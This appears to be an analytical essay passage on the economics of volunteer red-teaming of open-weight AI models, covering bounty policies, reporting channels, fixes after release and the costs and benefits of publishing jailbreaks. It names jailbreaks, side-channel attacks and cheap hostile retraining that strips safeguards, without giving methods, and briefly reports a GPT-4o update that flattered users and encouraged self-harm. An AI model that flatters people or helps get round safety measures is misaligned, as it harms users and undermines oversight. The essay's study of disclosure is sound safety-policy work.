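Companies that pay for flaws often exclude the kinds that volunteers find. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 companies with AI products handle flaw reports from outsiders. About 40% paid bounties and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 48 companies mentioned AI-specific flaws. Eleven of their policies mentioned jailbreaks and three accepted them. Seven mentioned hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and one accepted them.

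The companies gave practical reasons for their exclusions. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Meta excluded problems that people can't reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded some that "cannot be fixed directly". The nurse's dosing error would probably count as a hallucination or as harmful output, which 12 policies excluded and 10 accepted.

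Companies pay more readily for flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction (copying a closed model through its public interface). The developer of an open-weight model has already given the weights away, so it has no reason to pay for reports of extraction.

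Deployers have more to lose when a model gives one of their own customers a bad answer, but perhaps not enough to pay for a test. Suppose a finding would cost $2,000 to reproduce and would save $200 for each deployer that acts on it. No deployer would commission the test alone. Eleven could split the cost and each save money, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Shabman and Batie's demand condition can therefore hold for the group even when it fails for every individual buyer. The lack of a buyer suggests that nobody would replace the volunteer, but it doesn't prove that the finding is worth less than $2,000.

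Some testing would continue anyway, because companies publish results for their own reasons. Scale AI, which sells testing services, ran 1,849 cyber misuse prompts on a range of models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model broke the rules 44% of the time, compared with under 16% for every leading closed model. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a separate comparison of AI agents in which open-weight models also did worst. Volunteer work that repeats comparisons like these has a replacement cost close to zero, because the results are already free.

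A company may also depend on other people's free work and have to pay if it disappears. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index is meant to help users and decision-makers choose a model, and it combines four public evaluations with one the company developed. If nobody maintained the public ones, the company would have to replace them or publish a narrower index, but it would have much less reason to replace a test of dosing advice in Tagalog.

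Hosting platforms, where developers publish their weights, want to keep dangerous material off their sites, but they carry far more models than they can check. Casper and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that violate their policies. One recorded payment was for work in *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), which examined 972,546 public AI applications on three platforms for security flaws. Hugging Face fixed several of the reported problems and paid the researchers $2,369. At a security analyst's rate of $71.61 an hour, that would buy 33 hours of work, surely a small part of what the study took. The payment was for flaws in the platform's own security, such as ways to steal private logs, and not for problems with model outputs.

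Insurers could solve part of the deployers' problem, because one insurer may cover many deployers. Imagine that 1,000 deployers run a model, that 100 of them would act on a warning, and that each of those would avoid a $200 loss. An insurer that fully covered half of those 100 deployers would save $10,000 in claims from a $2,000 test, so it would have a reason to pay even if its competitors benefited too. But excluding AI errors from its policies or raising premiums might be cheaper. The insurer would also need to know which model each customer runs, and some customers don't know that themselves.

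Governments are the natural buyers of information that no seller can charge for, because they can tax everyone who benefits. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a prize contest with Gray Swan, and Singapore has organised its own challenges. In the United States, however, the Trump administration told leading AI companies in August 2026 that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering only open-weight models from American companies. The review is voluntary even for other models, and the White House had no plans to publish the rules.

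*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials might review open-weight models later if their capabilities increase sharply. Even if it had covered open-weight models, a review that selects models for their hacking ability would probably not have caught a dosing error.

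The US government may expect others to run such tests, so the exemption doesn't show that it considers them worthless. Governments can rely on one another's tests much as deployers can, since a test that Britain pays for is just as useful to the US. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the risks of open-weight models as "an area of mutual interest" because the models spread across borders.

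### Where reports go

A finding can make people safer only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and people who run incident databases. It concluded that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" its equivalent for ordinary software.

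Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know that some of the channels for reporting flaws existed, or which one to use for a particular flaw. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Experts who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive reports wanted details such as the exact version of the model and how the person had accessed it.

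Organisations rarely pass reports on to each other, which leads to both duplicated and lost reports. To tell five companies about a weakness their models share, a tester has to fill in five forms that ask for much the same information. If the tester fills in only one, the other four companies may never hear about the problem. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Duplicates also add to the work of sorting reports, and security researchers warned that people could flood a system with reports that differ only in the wording of the prompt.

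Volunteers who test open-weight models often have fewer reporting systems to choose from. Four of the 12 belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and cover only those companies' products. A volunteer who finds a flaw in Alibaba's Qwen would have to use one of the other eight, which accept reports about any company's AI system. The organisations that run those eight can record the flaw or contact Alibaba, but they can't fix the model.

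Longpre and colleagues built a free reporting form, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers yes to the third gets guidance on contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The answers to the first two determine which questions follow. If the nurse caught the error before a patient acted on it, she might answer no to all three, and would then have only six required fields to complete.

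The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read, with suggestions for where to send it. The nurse could just download the file, or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. This would save her time, but it wouldn't tell her which clinics run the model. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers test early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, but they haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for later work the flaws passed on when people retrain a model or build on it, which is how open-weight models usually spread.

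Finding the right person to tell about a flaw can take work. *Your Space is My Zone* reports that some applications on the hosting platforms listed no email address for their owners, so the researchers had to post a public request for contact details and wait for a reply before they could describe the flaw in private.

AI providers may not act on the vulnerability reports they receive. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from indirect clues. The research team told 28 AI providers about it in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had introduced defences, but other providers declined to, and several never answered despite repeated messages. If contacting each provider took an hour, an invented figure, contacting all 28 would cost about $2,000 at a security analyst's rate. An estimate based only on hours of testing would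 leave out this cost.

### What can change after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way once people had downloaded it.

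A hosting platform can delete a flawed model from its site. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, deletion is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but determined ones can still use copies saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Companies that have built the old version into their products inherit its flaws, whether or not they know about them.

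A corrected version can still help many people, because many deployers will eventually want a newer model anyway. The value of the finding depends on how quickly they switch. Those that have heavily customised an old model may be the slowest, since they would have to redo the customisation.

Deployers can also add their own filters, such as the separate safety models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released to go with their open-weight ones. Anyone who runs the model can switch such a filter off, so it won't stop a person who wants harmful answers. But a clinic trying to avoid dosing errors has no reason to switch it off. A general safety filter might not recognise a wrong dose, but after reading the nurse's post, the clinic could send all questions about doses to a pharmacist. Findings about accidental harm are therefore easier to act on after release than findings about misuse.

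Warnings cost less than either of these. In one documented case, the DEF CON organisers responded to an outsider's finding by adding a warning about professional advice to OLMo's model card, though the model's weights stayed the same. The outsider won a prize and may have been on salary, so this is only partly a case of volunteer work. The warning would protect people only if they read it before relying on the model for legal advice.

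People who use altered copies under another name are harder to warn. Researchers are developing ways to work out a model's ancestry from its weights, which could show who needs a warning. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping these relationships across a site like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, but common changes such as retraining or compression can make current marks undetectable.

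Findings may also lead to better ways of training models. One of the more promising is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues note, however, that filtering had little effect in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, and that a model trained without information on biological threats could still answer questions about them when somebody gave it a relevant textbook or paper.

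Defences added after training are weaker. In independent tests, the best have withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, and even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update, calls methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models "immature" overall.

Volunteers could help by trying unusual ways of altering a model. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which concern how to test tampered models. A defence that survives one kind of alteration may fail against another, and no existing set of tests covers them all. The work may also benefit closed models, because their developers often adopt methods first developed on open ones. Those developers are therefore possible buyers too, although they can read the published research for free.

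Governments may use findings as evidence when they write rules. Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Test results can support or challenge such an argument. It would be almost impossible, though, to work out how much of any law's benefit came from one volunteer's testing. Officials may also have good evidence and still decide not to act.

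All of these routes work better before release, when the developer can still change the weights or keep them private. Volunteers usually can't test a model until they can download it. A developer could let a small group of outsiders test the model first and widen access in stages, but none of the ten technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined mentioned doing this.

### Harm avoided minus harm enabled

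A public post about a flaw may warn deployers and help misusers at the same time. Its net value is

N = A − E

where A is the harm that people avoid because of the post and E is the harm that it enables. Suppose a post reaches 1,000 deployers, 10% of them act on it, and each of those avoids a loss of $200. Then A is 1,000 × 0.1 × $200, or $20,000. The table compares two possible amounts of added misuse. As before, all the numbers are invented.

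| | Less misuse | More misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm enabled | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Net value | +$5,000 | −$10,000 |
| Replacement cost | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The replacement cost stays at $2,000 because the tester did the same work in both cases. A statistician who used it to measure benefit would count a post that did $10,000 of damage as a $2,000 benefit.

The result also depends on how many deployers act. The post breaks even when 7.5% of them act if misuse totals $15,000, and when 15% act if it totals $30,000. Delivering warnings better could therefore make a harmful disclosure useful with no change in the testing.

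Defenders of publication reply that misusers may find the flaw anyway. If so, the post is responsible for only part of the misuse that follows it. The same is true of the benefits, since deployers might have learned about the flaw from somebody else. Let q be the chance that misusers would have found it without the post and r the chance that deployers would have. The formula becomes

N = (1 − r)A − (1 − q)E

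If q is 50% and r is zero, the harm enabled in the worse case falls from $30,000 to $15,000, and the net value rises from −$10,000 to +$5,000. If r is also 50%, the net value is −$5,000. The post helps most when attackers would have found the flaw without it and deployers would not, so it is not enough to show that attackers would have found it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies similar reasoning to model releases, using the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The report warns that many small additions can add up to a large increase. Published jailbreaks could add up in the same way, even if each one seemed harmless when it appeared.

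The contests give some idea of how q might vary. At DEF CON, many reports reflected the same mistake in OLMo's filter settings, and secrecy is unlikely to protect anyone for long when a weakness is that easy to find. Anthropic's early filters, however, withstood two months of attacks, so publishing a universal jailbreak for them, if anyone had found one, might have given attackers something they couldn't easily have found themselves.

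Secrecy also puts deployers at risk, because they can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. With a closed service, a tester can tell the company, wait for a repair and then publish. The Whisper Leak researchers gave providers about five months. Waiting achieves less with an open-weight model, because old copies will still have the flaw afterward. The tester also can't privately reach every deployer, since nobody has a complete list.

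One compromise is to describe the flaw without explaining how to exploit it. A tester could report that a certain type of prompt defeats a model's safeguards half the time and share the exact prompts only with people who need them. Deployers would know to be careful, but they would find it harder to check the claim or test their filters. Longpre and colleagues think confusing reporting channels contribute to a culture in which people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, so simpler reporting might reduce the harm.

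How much a published jailbreak adds to misuse also depends on who reads it. Someone with the skill to retrain an open-weight model can remove its safeguards cheaply and hardly needs a jailbreak. The extra harm is more likely to come from people without that skill. Some may also use it against closed models, since attackers can look for weaknesses in an open-weight model and try them on similar closed ones. The operator of a closed model can at least respond to a public jailbreak by changing the service for everyone.

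*Beyond the Binary* notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence that they are safe. The lack of catastrophes is also weak evidence about the harm from any single post, which could still enable a good deal of fraud or harassment. Researchers could learn more by recording how often people independently discover the same flaw, how soon attackers start using it after publication, and what deployers do when they hear about it.

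The nurse's post is of very little use to misusers, because few people could profit from a chatbot's mistake about doses. Its net value is probably positive if even one clinic acts on it. Estimating that value would require asking the clinics whether they saw the post and what they changed.
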